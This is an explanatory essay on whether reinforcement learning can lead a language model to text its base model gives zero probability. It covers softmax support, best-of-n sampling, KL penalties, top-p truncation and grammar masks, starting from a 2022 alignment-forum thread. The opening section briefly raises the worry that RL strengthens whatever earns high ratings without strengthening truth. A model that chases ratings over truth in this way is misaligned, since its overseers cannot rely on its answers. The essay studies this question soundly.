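# Can reinforcement learning reach text that a language model gives zero probability, when sampling cannot?

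## The claim, the reply and the terms they use

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and produces text by sampling, which means drawing at random according to those probabilities. Developers who want better answers from an existing model can sample many answers and keep the one that scores highest, which leaves the model unchanged. Or they can train the model further by reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the probabilities so that high-scoring answers come up more often. The question is whether RL can also lead a model to text that had a probability of exactly zero before the training, which sampling from the original model could never produce.

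A short version of this thought, and the standard reply to it, appear in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, posted on 14 December 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. In RLHF, or RL from human feedback, the scores come from people's judgements of the model's answers. A commenter with the username davidad had argued that RL breaks useful correlations in a model's text, such as the one between looking well reasoned and being coherent, while filtering a model's outputs preserves them. Erik Jenner came to accept part of this, and Lawrence Chan asked why. Jenner answered that changing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) might strengthen whatever produces high ratings without strengthening whatever produces truth.

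Chan then tried to put Jenner's point in terms of probability, guessing that RL without regularisation to keep the new model near the original can sometimes lead to "trajectories that have zero probability wrt the base distribution", and that sampling cannot. For example, RL might break a correlation that held without exception in the original training text. In the same comment, Chan rejected the claim as "false for LMs without top-p sampling or floating point rounding errors". Every token has a score above minus infinity, so its probability is above zero, and enough sampling will also produce the trajectories that RL found. Chan then called this a "super pedantic point". RL often arrives at sentences that are 30 or more nats improbable under the original model, and nobody will draw the roughly 10^13 samples that correspond to 30 nats.

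Jenner replied "No, I'm not claiming that", and said the worry was about which high-scoring answers RL settles on when the selection pressure is equal. Chan saw no disagreement. So the zero-probability claim was one person's reconstruction of another's view, and no one in the thread defended it.

The claim still deserves a close look, because exact zeros have since appeared in formal work that argues the opposite. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that RL cannot reach an answer to which the original model gives zero probability. They then concede, much as Chan did, that a softmax output layer gives every answer a nonzero probability.

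### Trajectories and their probabilities

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. An additional symbol marks the end of a text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens from such a vocabulary.

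A trajectory is one complete sequence of tokens that a model produces in answer to a prompt. The base model is the model before RL, and q(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with trajectory y. The policy is the model during or after RL, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives that answer. The shorter forms q(y) and π(y) omit the prompt where it does not matter.

The model does not store a probability for each trajectory. It computes a distribution over the next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The chain rule of probability then gives the whole trajectory's probability as a product:

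q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

and so on up to the end marker. A product of positive numbers is positive, and a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero. A trajectory can therefore have probability zero only if, at some step, its next token did.

These products get small quickly, so it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an event of probability e^-30 is 30 nats improbable. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a trajectory of probability 0.09, or 2.4 nats. A trajectory of a thousand tokens is about 105 nats improbable even if each token has probability 0.9.

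That last figure is a reason to read the 2022 exchange carefully. Almost any exact text of some length is very improbable, yet the base model produces such texts every time it runs. Developers usually care about the total probability of a set of trajectories, such as all those that end in the right answer. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on RL for reasoning, defines a prompt's success probability this way, as the chance that a draw from the policy lands in the set of correct trajectories. That chance could be 0.3 even if every trajectory in the set had an improbability of 100 nats. Chan's 30 nats would be unremarkable if it were the improbability of one exact long answer.

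### Softmax and support

The next-token probabilities come out of a function called softmax. At each step the network computes one real number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 2 and −10. Their probabilities are about 0.953, 0.047 and 0.0000003. The last token has a log probability of about −15 nats and would turn up about three times in ten million draws. Its probability would be zero only if its logit were minus infinity, which is Chan's point about scores.

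The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability strictly above zero. *Reconciling the Discrete-Continuous Divide* (2021) gives this definition for a single choice among symbols, and says that a distribution has full support when the set includes every symbol. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) says that softmax "always has full support", treats this as a drawback, and proposes a replacement, sparsemax, that can output exact zeros.

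For trajectories, the base model's support is likewise the set of all y with q(y) above zero, and it is full if it contains every permitted finite trajectory. (Wu and colleagues use the word more narrowly and count only correct answers.) A model with full support can still give trajectories probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* gives a toy model whose vocabulary is the single letter a, where a string of n letters has probability 2^-(n+1). These probabilities sum to one and none is zero, but a string of 42 letters has a log-probability of about -30 nats.

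The policy π is absolutely continuous with respect to the base model q if π gives zero probability to all text to which q gives zero probability, meaning that RL has added nothing to the support. When q has full support, this holds for every possible policy, because there is no text outside the support to add.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on how far the policy has moved:

KL(π, q) = the average, over trajectories y drawn from π, of log π(y) − log q(y)

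Suppose a policy always gives the same answer, y, and the base model gave y with probability e^-30. The divergence is 30 nats. If the base model had given y probability zero, log q(y) would be minus infinity and the divergence would be infinite. The measure is asymmetric, and a policy that drops answers the base model used to give need not have a large divergence. If the policy always gives one answer that had probability one half under the base model, it drops all the others, but the divergence is only 0.7 nats.

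### Best-of-n and RL fine-tuning

In this dispute, "sampling" means best-of-n, also called filtering. Best-of-n draws n trajectories from the base model, scores each with a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people prefer), and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which Chan pointed to in the thread, describes this procedure. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, and its output is always one of the n draws. The sampling half of the 2022 claim is therefore true by construction, because best-of-n cannot return text outside the base model's support (the text to which the model gives nonzero probability).

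The claim that "enough sampling" will find any trajectory with nonzero probability follows from arithmetic. If a trajectory has probability ε, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which approaches one as n grows.

Best-of-n moves the output distribution away from the base model's only slowly as n grows. Gao and colleagues compute the divergence between the two as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for a thousand samples and 10 nats for sixty thousand.

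In each round of RL fine-tuning, the current policy produces a batch of rollouts, which are trajectories sampled for scoring. A reward function gives each rollout a numerical score, and the training algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) similarly describes the common recipe for mathematics and code, in which rewards come from an automatic check such as a unit test. This variant is called RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

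RL samples the next batch from the adjusted policy, whereas best-of-n always samples from the base model. Each round of RL starts where the last one ended, so small changes to the policy can add up to a large one. When Gao and colleagues trained without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and it was far larger with RL than with best-of-n.

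Many recipes do include such a penalty, and this is the regularisation in Chan's wording. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out what difference it makes to the ideal end point of training. If the objective is reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

π(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

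where r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Since q(y) is a factor in the formula, a trajectory with zero base probability keeps it, whatever its reward. Take the penalty away and q drops out of the objective. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or shares it among several if they tie, and nothing in the objective requires that sequence to have been possible before. This is the most favourable ground for the 2022 claim. But it concerns the policy that would be optimal, and a training run that learns from its own rollouts may never get there.

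### Four questions in one claim

Given these definitions, the claim splits into four questions. A person can answer yes to some and no to others, and several of the published disagreements seem to arise this way.

1. Are there exact zeros in the model? Chan's reply is mostly an answer to this question: finite logits go in, so positive probabilities come out. Theorists often make the same assumption outright. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), for example, starts from a reference policy with full support and a softmax over whole responses. The answer depends on the output function, though, and is not a fact about language models as such. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows how sparsemax, in place of softmax, gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero.

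2. Are there exact zeros in the sampler? The software that draws tokens need not draw from the distribution that the network defines. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, and sets the rest to zero before the draw. Computer arithmetic can also round a very small number down to zero. Chan named both as exceptions. They mean that "the base distribution" is ambiguous between q and the distribution that actually generates the samples. A trajectory may be out of reach for best-of-n with top-p switched on and within reach of the same weights with it switched off, and in that case RL had no monopoly on it.

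3. Can RL leave the support? This question has content only if some zeros exist, which is why Chan's reply could pass over it. The formulas above leave it open, since they describe optimal policies and not the route to them. Wu and colleagues answer no for RL that learns only from the current policy's own samples: an answer that never appears among the rollouts never earns a reward, so no update can favour it. Whether that follows is less clear than it sounds, because all trajectories share one set of weights, and an update that rewards one of them shifts the probabilities of others that nobody sampled.

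4. Does any of this matter at realistic budgets? Here the line between zero and non-zero loses most of its importance, and practical reach takes its place: whether a trajectory is probable enough to turn up within a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues make a similar move when they replace the support with an "empirical support", which contains only the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small cutoff such as 10^-4. An answer can enter or leave that set during training without any probability ever touching zero. Experimenters usually approach the matter through pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. As *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* recounts, one line of work finds that RLVR often raises pass@1 and does little for pass@k at large k, which suggests that the rewarded answers were within the base model's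 reach already. Chan's "pedantic" concedes that a yes or no about exact zeros leaves this question untouched, and so does the thread's underlying dispute over whether filtering is safer than RL, which Chan and Jenner went on to discuss without any zeros in it.

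## Whether a softmax model ever gives a sequence probability zero

A softmax gives every token a positive probability whenever all the logits are finite, and a short calculation shows how small that probability can get. At some step of the text, let M be the highest of the V logits and m the lowest, and call the difference R = M − m the logit range. The least probable token has probability exp(m) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. None of the V terms in that sum is larger than exp(M), so the sum is at most V × exp(M). Every token k therefore has

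pₖ ≥ exp(m) / (V × exp(M)) = e^(−R) / V

If the logits span a range of 30 nats and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token's probability is at least e^-30 / 100,000, which is e^-41.5 or about 10^-18. A 500-token sequence multiplies 500 such probabilities, so its probability is at least about 10^-9014.

A token's probability gets close to this worst-case floor only if nearly all the other tokens tie for the highest logit. More often one token's logit is far above the rest, so the softmax sum is close to exp(M) and the least likely token has a probability near e^-30, or about 10^-13.

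The argument so far doesn't rule out a prompt that drives the logits arbitrarily far apart, but the architecture of virtually all widely used language models does. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes how a normalisation layer just before the output rescales the hidden state (the list of numbers that the network has computed from the text so far) to a fixed length. A linear map then turns the hidden state into logits, which therefore always lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. The paper uses this ellipse to identify which model produced an output, but because an ellipse is bounded, the weights also limit the logit range for every prompt. Each of these models therefore has one probability floor f for every token in every context, and a trajectory of n tokens has probability at least f^n. RL changes the weights and therefore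 f, but f stays above zero as long as the weights are finite.

Korbak, who co-authored the work on KL penalties described above, used the same fact in a forum comment to argue against a toy model of chatbots. In the toy model, a chatbot that slips into a malicious character can never leave it. A softmax model has no such strictly absorbing states, because the tokens that lead out of the character always have some probability.

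### A correlation that never fails in the training data

The hard case is Chan's example, under Buck's post, of a correlation without exceptions. If B has always followed A, the model would seem to give "A without B" a probability of zero.

An older kind of language model, the n-gram model, does give some sequences probability zero. It estimates the probability of the next word by counting how often that word followed the previous few words in the training text, so a word that never followed them gets probability zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) points out that these counts are zero for almost every combination of words. A single unseen combination in a new text would make the model's measured error infinite, so developers smooth the counts by giving every word a little probability. Without smoothing, if one word always followed the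 same few words in the training text, the model would never produce a different word there, however many samples we drew.

Training a softmax network minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next. Suppose token a always follows a certain context and token b never does. The loss would be lowest if b had probability zero, but that would require an infinite gap between their logits.

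*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyzes this case in a simplified model, where the representations of the contexts are fixed and training adjusts only the final matrix that produces the logits. The loss reaches its lower bound only if every token that never follows a given context in the training set gets a softmax output of exactly zero in that context, which no finite weights can achieve. But moving the weights by γ units in a suitable direction lowers the probability of each such token to e^-γ or less. Gradient descent moves the weights in this direction, and their size grows without limit. Thrampoulidis guarantees that such a direction exists when the representations have more dimensions than the training set has distinct contexts, which is not true of a large language model. Finite weights cannot produce an exact zero whether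 or not this condition holds.

Progress towards zero is also slow. The gradient of the loss with respect to b's logit is b's current probability, so the updates shrink as that probability falls. With a vocabulary of only a and b, equal starting logits and a step size of one, each step widens the gap between the logits by twice b's probability. After t steps, b's probability is roughly 1/(2t). It falls to about 5 × 10^-7, or 14.5 nats, after a million steps, and reaching 30 nats takes about five trillion.

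In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved the general version for data that a linear rule can classify without error. For such data, no finite weights minimize the loss. Under plain gradient descent, the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps *t*, and the loss falls like 1/*t*.

Real training runs differ from this in ways that change how fast b's probability falls. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a fading gradient slows it much less and b could become very improbable far sooner. Weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards zero, has the opposite effect and makes even the ideal final weights finite. But under any of these methods, a finite number of finite steps leaves a finite gap.

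Tokenisation provides a test case that applies to every softmax model. The program that cuts text into tokens could often cut the same text in several ways ("the" as one token, or as "t" and "he"), but it normally uses one fixed way, called the canonical one. The training data therefore contain practically no non-canonical token strings. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) observes that a softmax model still gives every such string a nonzero, typically small probability. The paper treats the probability lost to these strings as a defect and proposes ways to remove it.

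Whether the leftover probability counts as an error depends on whether it is measured as a logarithm or as a plain probability. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the example of "ate" after "I went to the". If the true probability is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so any finite estimate is infinitely far off. Measured as a plain probability, the same estimate might be off by one in a billion.

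### Where exact zeros do occur

The proof assumed finite logits, a softmax output, and sampling from the unmodified softmax probabilities. Exact zeros appear when one of these assumptions fails. Top-p sampling and rounding, the two exceptions Chan named, have their own sections below, and the other exceptions are simpler.

**Masks.** Developers often need output in a strict format, such as a program or a call to other software. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the software works out at each step which tokens the grammar allows and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity, making their probabilities exactly zero. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts masks, which remove continuations from the support, with methods that only shift probabilities. It also measures how much freedom a mask leaves by summing the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens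 over the steps. Text that the grammar fixes completely scores zero bits, while an unconstrained token from a vocabulary of 100,000 scores about 16.6 bits.

These zeros come from the software around the model. RL can't reach text that stays masked during training. If a developer removes the mask, sampling from the base model can reach that text too.

Padding the vocabulary can also produce zeros, but these matter less. Hardware runs faster when the vocabulary size is a multiple of a number such as 64, so a developer might extend GPT-2's 50,257 entries to 50,304. The 47 extra entries stand for no text. Some programs mask them, which gives them probability zero, and others leave them with a small probability, but no permitted trajectory depends on them in either case.

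**Temperature zero.** Samplers usually divide the logits by a temperature, T, before applying the softmax, which changes the logit range from R to R/T. At a temperature of 0.1, a range of 30 nats becomes 300, and the lower bound on a single token's probability drops to about e^-311.5, which is still above zero. At T = 0 the division is impossible, so software instead picks the most probable token every time. This is greedy decoding, which Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues describe as the extreme case of truncation. Unless there are ties, one trajectory then has probability one and all the others have zero. Best-of-n is useless at this setting because all n samples are the same.

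**Other output functions.** Sparsemax, introduced above as an alternative to softmax, subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and sets any negative result to zero:

pₖ = max(zₖ − τ, 0)

τ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the logits 5, 2 and −10 from the earlier softmax example, τ is 4 and the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. A token gets all the probability if its logit is at least one unit higher than every other logit. Entmax is a family of functions ranging from softmax to sparsemax, and all of them except softmax can produce exact zeros.

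The original claim is strongest for models that use sparsemax. There, a perfect correlation in the training data could produce a probability of exactly zero after a finite amount of training, because sparsemax needs only a finite gap between logits. The zero would come from the model itself, so changing the sampler or removing a mask would not eliminate it. Mainstream large language models use softmax, so this case is mostly theoretical.

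**Length limits.** Every real system stops after some maximum number of tokens, so any longer trajectory has probability zero under that system. This is why the definition of full support covers only *permitted* trajectories. Comparing a base model with an RL-trained model can be misleading if their limits differ. If a developer samples the base model with a limit of 2,000 tokens but trains with a limit of 8,000, RL may well produce solutions longer than 2,000 tokens, which were impossible for the base model only because of its shorter limit.

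**Infinite sequences.** Without a length limit, a model could in principle generate an infinite sequence, and for such sequences probability zero does not mean impossible. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of tossing a fair coin forever. Any particular infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability ½ × ½ × ½ × …, which is zero, yet the tosses must produce one of these sequences. This is a good reason to define support over finite trajectories only.

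A model is *tight* if it produces a finite text with probability one. Du and colleagues proved that every Transformer (the standard architecture of today's language models) of fixed depth is tight. A Transformer's hidden states stay within a bounded region however long the text gets, so the probability of the end marker never falls below some positive minimum e. The chance that the text is still running after n steps is therefore at most (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. This guarantee may be weak in practice, because if e were the 10^-18 worked out above, the theorem would still allow texts of around 10^18 tokens.

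A model can be tight without having full support, or the other way around. Du and colleagues describe a model whose end marker has probability 0.1 at every second step and zero in between. It always stops, so it is tight, but it only produces texts of odd length. They also build a small recurrent network (an older design that reads a text one token at a time) over the single letter a, in which the end marker has probability 1/(e^t + 1) at step t. This network has full support because every finite string of a's has a positive probability. But the chance of stopping falls so fast that the probabilities of all the finite strings add up to only about 0.70, and in the remaining cases the network never stops.

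The sampling rule can also break tightness. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that a model that always stops can run forever when the rule considers only part of the vocabulary at each step, because the rule may exclude the end marker every time.

### Tokens that can never come first

Some tokens appear to have probability zero but do not. A language model's hidden state has perhaps a few thousand numbers, and a linear map has to produce a hundred thousand logits from them, so the logits cannot all vary independently. This limitation is called the softmax bottleneck. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues explain that a table of log-probabilities with one row per token and one column per context has rank (the number of linearly independent columns) at most d + 1, where d is the size of the hidden state. Many next-token distributions are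 therefore impossible for the model to express, however it is trained.

One possible effect is a token that is never the most probable in any context. Each token has a weight vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens and the fourth one's vector is the average of the other three. Its logit is then always the average of the other three logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and greedy decoding will never pick this token. But when the other three logits are equal, the fourth equals them too, and the token has a probability of one quarter.

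In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for unargmaxable tokens and found them in 13 of 143 translation models and none of 7 language models. The tokens they found were rare, noisy vocabulary entries. A small hidden state does not make such tokens inevitable. It limits rank, which according to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) restricts the distributions a model can express but in theory does not affect greedy decoding. Even when a model has such tokens, ordinary sampling can draw them, and best-of-n can return text that contains them.

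### What full support is worth

Chan's reply therefore holds for a standard model under plain sampling, setting aside rounding. It is less clear how much this establishes, because even a program that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives every text a nonzero probability. For any 500-token text, that probability is 10^-2500, about 6,500 orders of magnitude above the minimum of 10^-9014 guaranteed for the trained model. A test based on the minimum probability of an arbitrary text would favor the random program.

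The trained model is better because of where it puts most of its probability. If its loss averages one nat per token on a good 500-token solution, it gives that exact solution a probability of about 10^-217. The total probability of all good solutions is again what matters, and the uniform program gives each of them only 10^-2500. Both generators have full support, so that property doesn't distinguish them, just as it doesn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

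An argument on the forum LessWrong starts from this weakness and relies on the difference between a neural network and the algorithm it has learned. Suppose developers train a network to act as a calculator. Because its last layer is a softmax, the network gives some probability to answering "2 + 2 =" with "duck". But the calculator algorithm would never output "duck", and if something forces the network to do so, the network has stopped running that algorithm and is just behaving randomly.

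The commenter then applied this to large language models, using the example of a present-day model forced to output, word for word, a solution to the P versus NP problem from the year 3000. The softmax gives that text a positive probability, but on this view the computations inside the network would not correspond to any line of thought that the learned algorithm can follow. Up to some number of samples, then, the rare ones should be unusual but genuine products of the algorithm. Far beyond that number, say at a googol (10^100), they should be the sort of thing a randomly initialised network might emit. The commenter concluded that RL, which makes small changes to an algorithm already learned, can pick out the best of the genuine trajectories but cannot reach the other kind.

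This shows something that comparing supports leaves out, which is that a correct answer can come up without any process that tends towards correct answers. Hewitt and colleagues describe a related idea more formally. They treat a language model's next-word distribution as a mixture, with λ parts the true distribution of language and 1 − λ parts a nearly uniform smoothing distribution. If λ is 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, a word that the true distribution excludes gets a probability of about four in a million, all of it from the smoothing part. "Duck" would be such a word. They also smoothed a model that looks at five words at a time with the uniform distribution. As soon as it drew a word that the counts excluded, the preceding words formed a history absent from its training data, and the text turned into unrelated words.

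The network computes all its probabilities before the sampler draws anything, so the same computation gives "4" nearly all the probability and "duck" almost none, whichever is drawn. Drawing "duck" therefore does not seem to mean that the network has malfunctioned. A malfunction could only begin at the next step, when the network has to continue a text containing "duck", and whether it does is an empirical question. A five-word model has learned nothing it can use in a new context, but neural networks share what they learn between similar contexts and may recover from an odd word.

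The predicted shift also rests on a doubtful assumption, that very improbable trajectories are the broken ones. Suppose every token in a 500-token trajectory has a surprisal of 2 nats. The total is 1,000 nats, though no single step is strange. Suppose another trajectory of the same length has 499 tokens at 0.1 nats and one at 40, for a total of about 90. The second trajectory contains the "duck", yet it is far more probable than the first. A long, original proof might well resemble the first. A trajectory's total probability is therefore a poor guide to where the line between the algorithm and the noise falls, if there is one.

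Even for short sentences, a language model's probabilities don't reliably separate impossible events from unlikely ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences about the two kinds of event. Under some conditions, every model tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at giving the unlikely event a higher probability than the impossible one. The models gave a higher probability to a car being given a parking ticket "by the brake" than "by the explorer". The test covered events in the world, not steps of reasoning, so it bears only indirectly on the calculator argument.

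A commenter in the LessWrong thread disputed the conclusion about RL. The thread began with experiments in which base models overtook their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts at each question. The commenter pointed out that this could happen just because the base model's answers are more varied, and that it doesn't show which computations RL strengthens. The commenter added that, because each round of RL builds on the last, training may drift from what the learned algorithm was likely to produce towards things that were merely possible for the base model. The commenter did not show that RL moves far in this way, but the calculator argument treats the learned algorithm as fixed, and a long training run has many chances to change it.

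## What top-p and other truncated sampling remove

Top-p sampling, the first of Chan's two exceptions, is common. On its page for the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, NVIDIA recommends temperature 1 and p = 0.95. At that setting, the software sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero at every step, and their original probabilities were not necessarily small.

### The rules

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p as nucleus sampling. Top-p keeps only the nucleus, the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then divides each of those probabilities by their total, so that they sum to one, and draws a token.

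Suppose six tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, and p is 0.9. The first two add up to only 0.85, and the third brings the total to 0.93. The nucleus therefore has three tokens, and dividing by 0.93 raises their probabilities to 0.645, 0.269 and 0.086. The fourth token, which plain sampling would draw about once in 25 tries, drops from 0.04 to exactly zero.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines min-p sampling as keeping every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. In the example, top-k with k = 3 keeps the same three tokens as top-p, and so does min-p with a fraction of 0.1, which puts the cutoff at 0.06. Setting k to 4 or the fraction to 0.05 would also keep the fourth token.

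Top-p can remove a token with a probability as high as 1 − p, because it removes a token only when the tokens ranked ahead of it already add up to at least p. For top-k the limit is 1/(k + 1). At p = 0.9, top-p can therefore remove a token with a probability of 0.1, which is a log probability of about −2.3 nats. Chan's example of text that nobody would ever draw had a log probability of −30 nats. Truncation can thus remove outputs that a developer would otherwise have seen in the first few dozen samples.

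### Whole trajectories

Truncated sampling gives a trajectory zero probability if it contains even one excluded token. If truncation excludes 7% of the probability at every step, as in the example, a 100-token trajectory drawn by plain sampling has a 0.93^100 chance, or about one in 1,400, of containing no excluded tokens. In real text, the next token is almost certain at many steps, and the excluded share there is far smaller. But even at 1% per step, a 1,000-token trajectory has only about a one in 23,000 chance of containing no excluded tokens.

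So top-p removes nearly all the long trajectories that the same weights produce without it. The surviving trajectories gain the lost probability, and in the 7% case a surviving 100-token trajectory becomes about 1,400 times as probable. Many of the removed trajectories presumably differ from a surviving one only in an odd choice of word. Best-of-n can still succeed if any correct trajectory survives.

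Truncated sampling can't produce a correct trajectory if all of them need an excluded token at the same point. Suppose a proof works only if it opens with the fourth token of the example. In 100 samples drawn without truncation, there is a 98% chance that at least one opens with that token, but with top-p at 0.9, none ever would.

Hewitt and colleagues found that top-p allowed only "Trump" after "Donald" and only "is" after "My name". They considered this undesirable, since a text might well discuss some other Donald. When a prompt had already repeated a phrase several times, top-p allowed only another repetition. When a prompt listed countries with their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, which they thought might be an advantage.

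### Why developers truncate

Holtzman and colleagues were trying to fix two problems with text generated by GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Searching for the most probable continuation produced endless repetition, and plain sampling produced incoherent text. For example, a prompt about unicorns in the Andes led to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". They blamed the incoherence on what they called the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability. If the tail receives 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one token from it, and the model then generates every later token from a context that includes the mistake.

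"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" compared 5,000 generated passages with human text by the probability the model assigned to each. Plain sampling produced text less probable than human writing, and top-p, with a well-chosen p, came closest to it. The paper's objection to top-k is that the number of sensible continuations changes from step to step. A fixed k cuts good options where dozens of words would fit and keeps bad ones where only one or two would. The set of tokens that top-p keeps, called the nucleus, grows and shrinks with the distribution, typically between one token and a thousand.

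Finlayson and colleagues supplied a proof that explains why a simple cutoff works so well. Suppose the model's log-probability for a token is never more than δ below the true one. Each valid token then has at least e^−δ times its true probability, so the valid tokens together have at least e^−δ. The tokens that the true distribution rules out share the remaining probability, at most 1 − e^−δ, so a cutoff at that level discards all of them. With δ = 0.05, the cutoff is about 0.049, which would remove the last three tokens in the six-token example.

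The guarantee does not protect valid tokens, which the same cutoff may also discard. If the model gives an invalid token more probability than a valid one, no cutoff can remove the invalid token and keep the valid one. Finlayson and colleagues try to keep some of the valid tokens that a cutoff would discard. Their method, based on the softmax bottleneck, uses the output weights to identify tokens that must have a nonzero true probability. In pilot tests, it did better than ordinary cutoffs at settings close to greedy decoding.

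Cross-entropy training can push a token's probability toward zero but never to exactly zero. Truncation does set some probabilities to exactly zero, though the choice of tokens is guesswork. This is usually worthwhile for a chatbot that gives one answer. The case for truncation is somewhat weaker with best-of-n, because the scoring step discards incoherent samples anyway and the developer is looking for a rare good one. Truncation may still help there if nearly every long sample would otherwise go wrong somewhere.

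### Texts that never end

Truncation otherwise only removes sequences, but in one unusual case it can produce a sequence to which the model gives probability zero. This happens when the rule excludes the end marker at every step, so the text never ends. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* proves this by constructing a network that always ranks the end marker last, so removing even one token per step is enough.

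Read literally, this means that best-of-n with truncation could leave the base model's support, which the 2022 claim said only RL could do. This matters little, because infinite sequences are not permitted trajectories and any length limit cuts them off. In practice, the text runs on too long. The same paper reports how often recurrent networks trained on Wikipedia articles produced continuations longer than 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. With plain sampling, they never did. With top-p at a very strict p of 0.2, one type of network did so 0.06% of the time and another 0.13%, and the problem became less common as p rose. Greedy decoding was much worse. With a small GPT-2, 38% of continuations had not stopped after 500 tokens. The paper's remedy for top-p and top-k is to keep the end marker available at every step.

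### A nucleus that moves

Suppose one developer runs best-of-n on the base model with p = 0.9, and another trains the model by RL, also sampling the rollouts with p = 0.9. For the first developer, the fourth token in the example has probability zero in every draw, because the weights never change.

The second developer's first batch of rollouts doesn't contain the token at that point either. But RL then changes the weights, which all contexts share, so rewards earned elsewhere can raise the token's logit here. If the logit rises by 1.1 while the others stay put, the token's odds triple, from 0.04 : 0.96 to 0.12 : 0.96. The probabilities at this step become:

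| Token | Base model | Base model, top-p 0.9 | After the update | After the update, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.645 | 0.556 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 |

The fourth token now ranks third. The top three tokens have a combined probability of 0.898, just short of p, so the nucleus also includes the old third token. The fourth token, which could never be sampled before, now appears in about one draw in nine. Its odds were tripled, but a factor of 1.84 would have been enough. Now that the token appears in rollouts, training can reinforce it directly if those rollouts score well.

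Here the 2022 claim is true if "the base distribution" means the distribution the sampler draws from. RL has reached a trajectory that sampling from the base model at the same setting could never produce, because its probability there was zero. At this step, the new truncated policy's KL divergence is infinite from the truncated base model but only 0.08 nats from the base model's full softmax, so a KL penalty computed from the full softmax would hardly discourage the change.

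The tokens that RL can most easily bring into the nucleus are those just outside it, though, and plain sampling finds these easily too, so reaching them is a small achievement. A token with a probability of 10^-9 at the same step would need its odds to rise about forty-million-fold, or 17.5 units of logit, before top-p included it. RL might do that over a long run, but the nucleus's ability to move is no reason to expect it.

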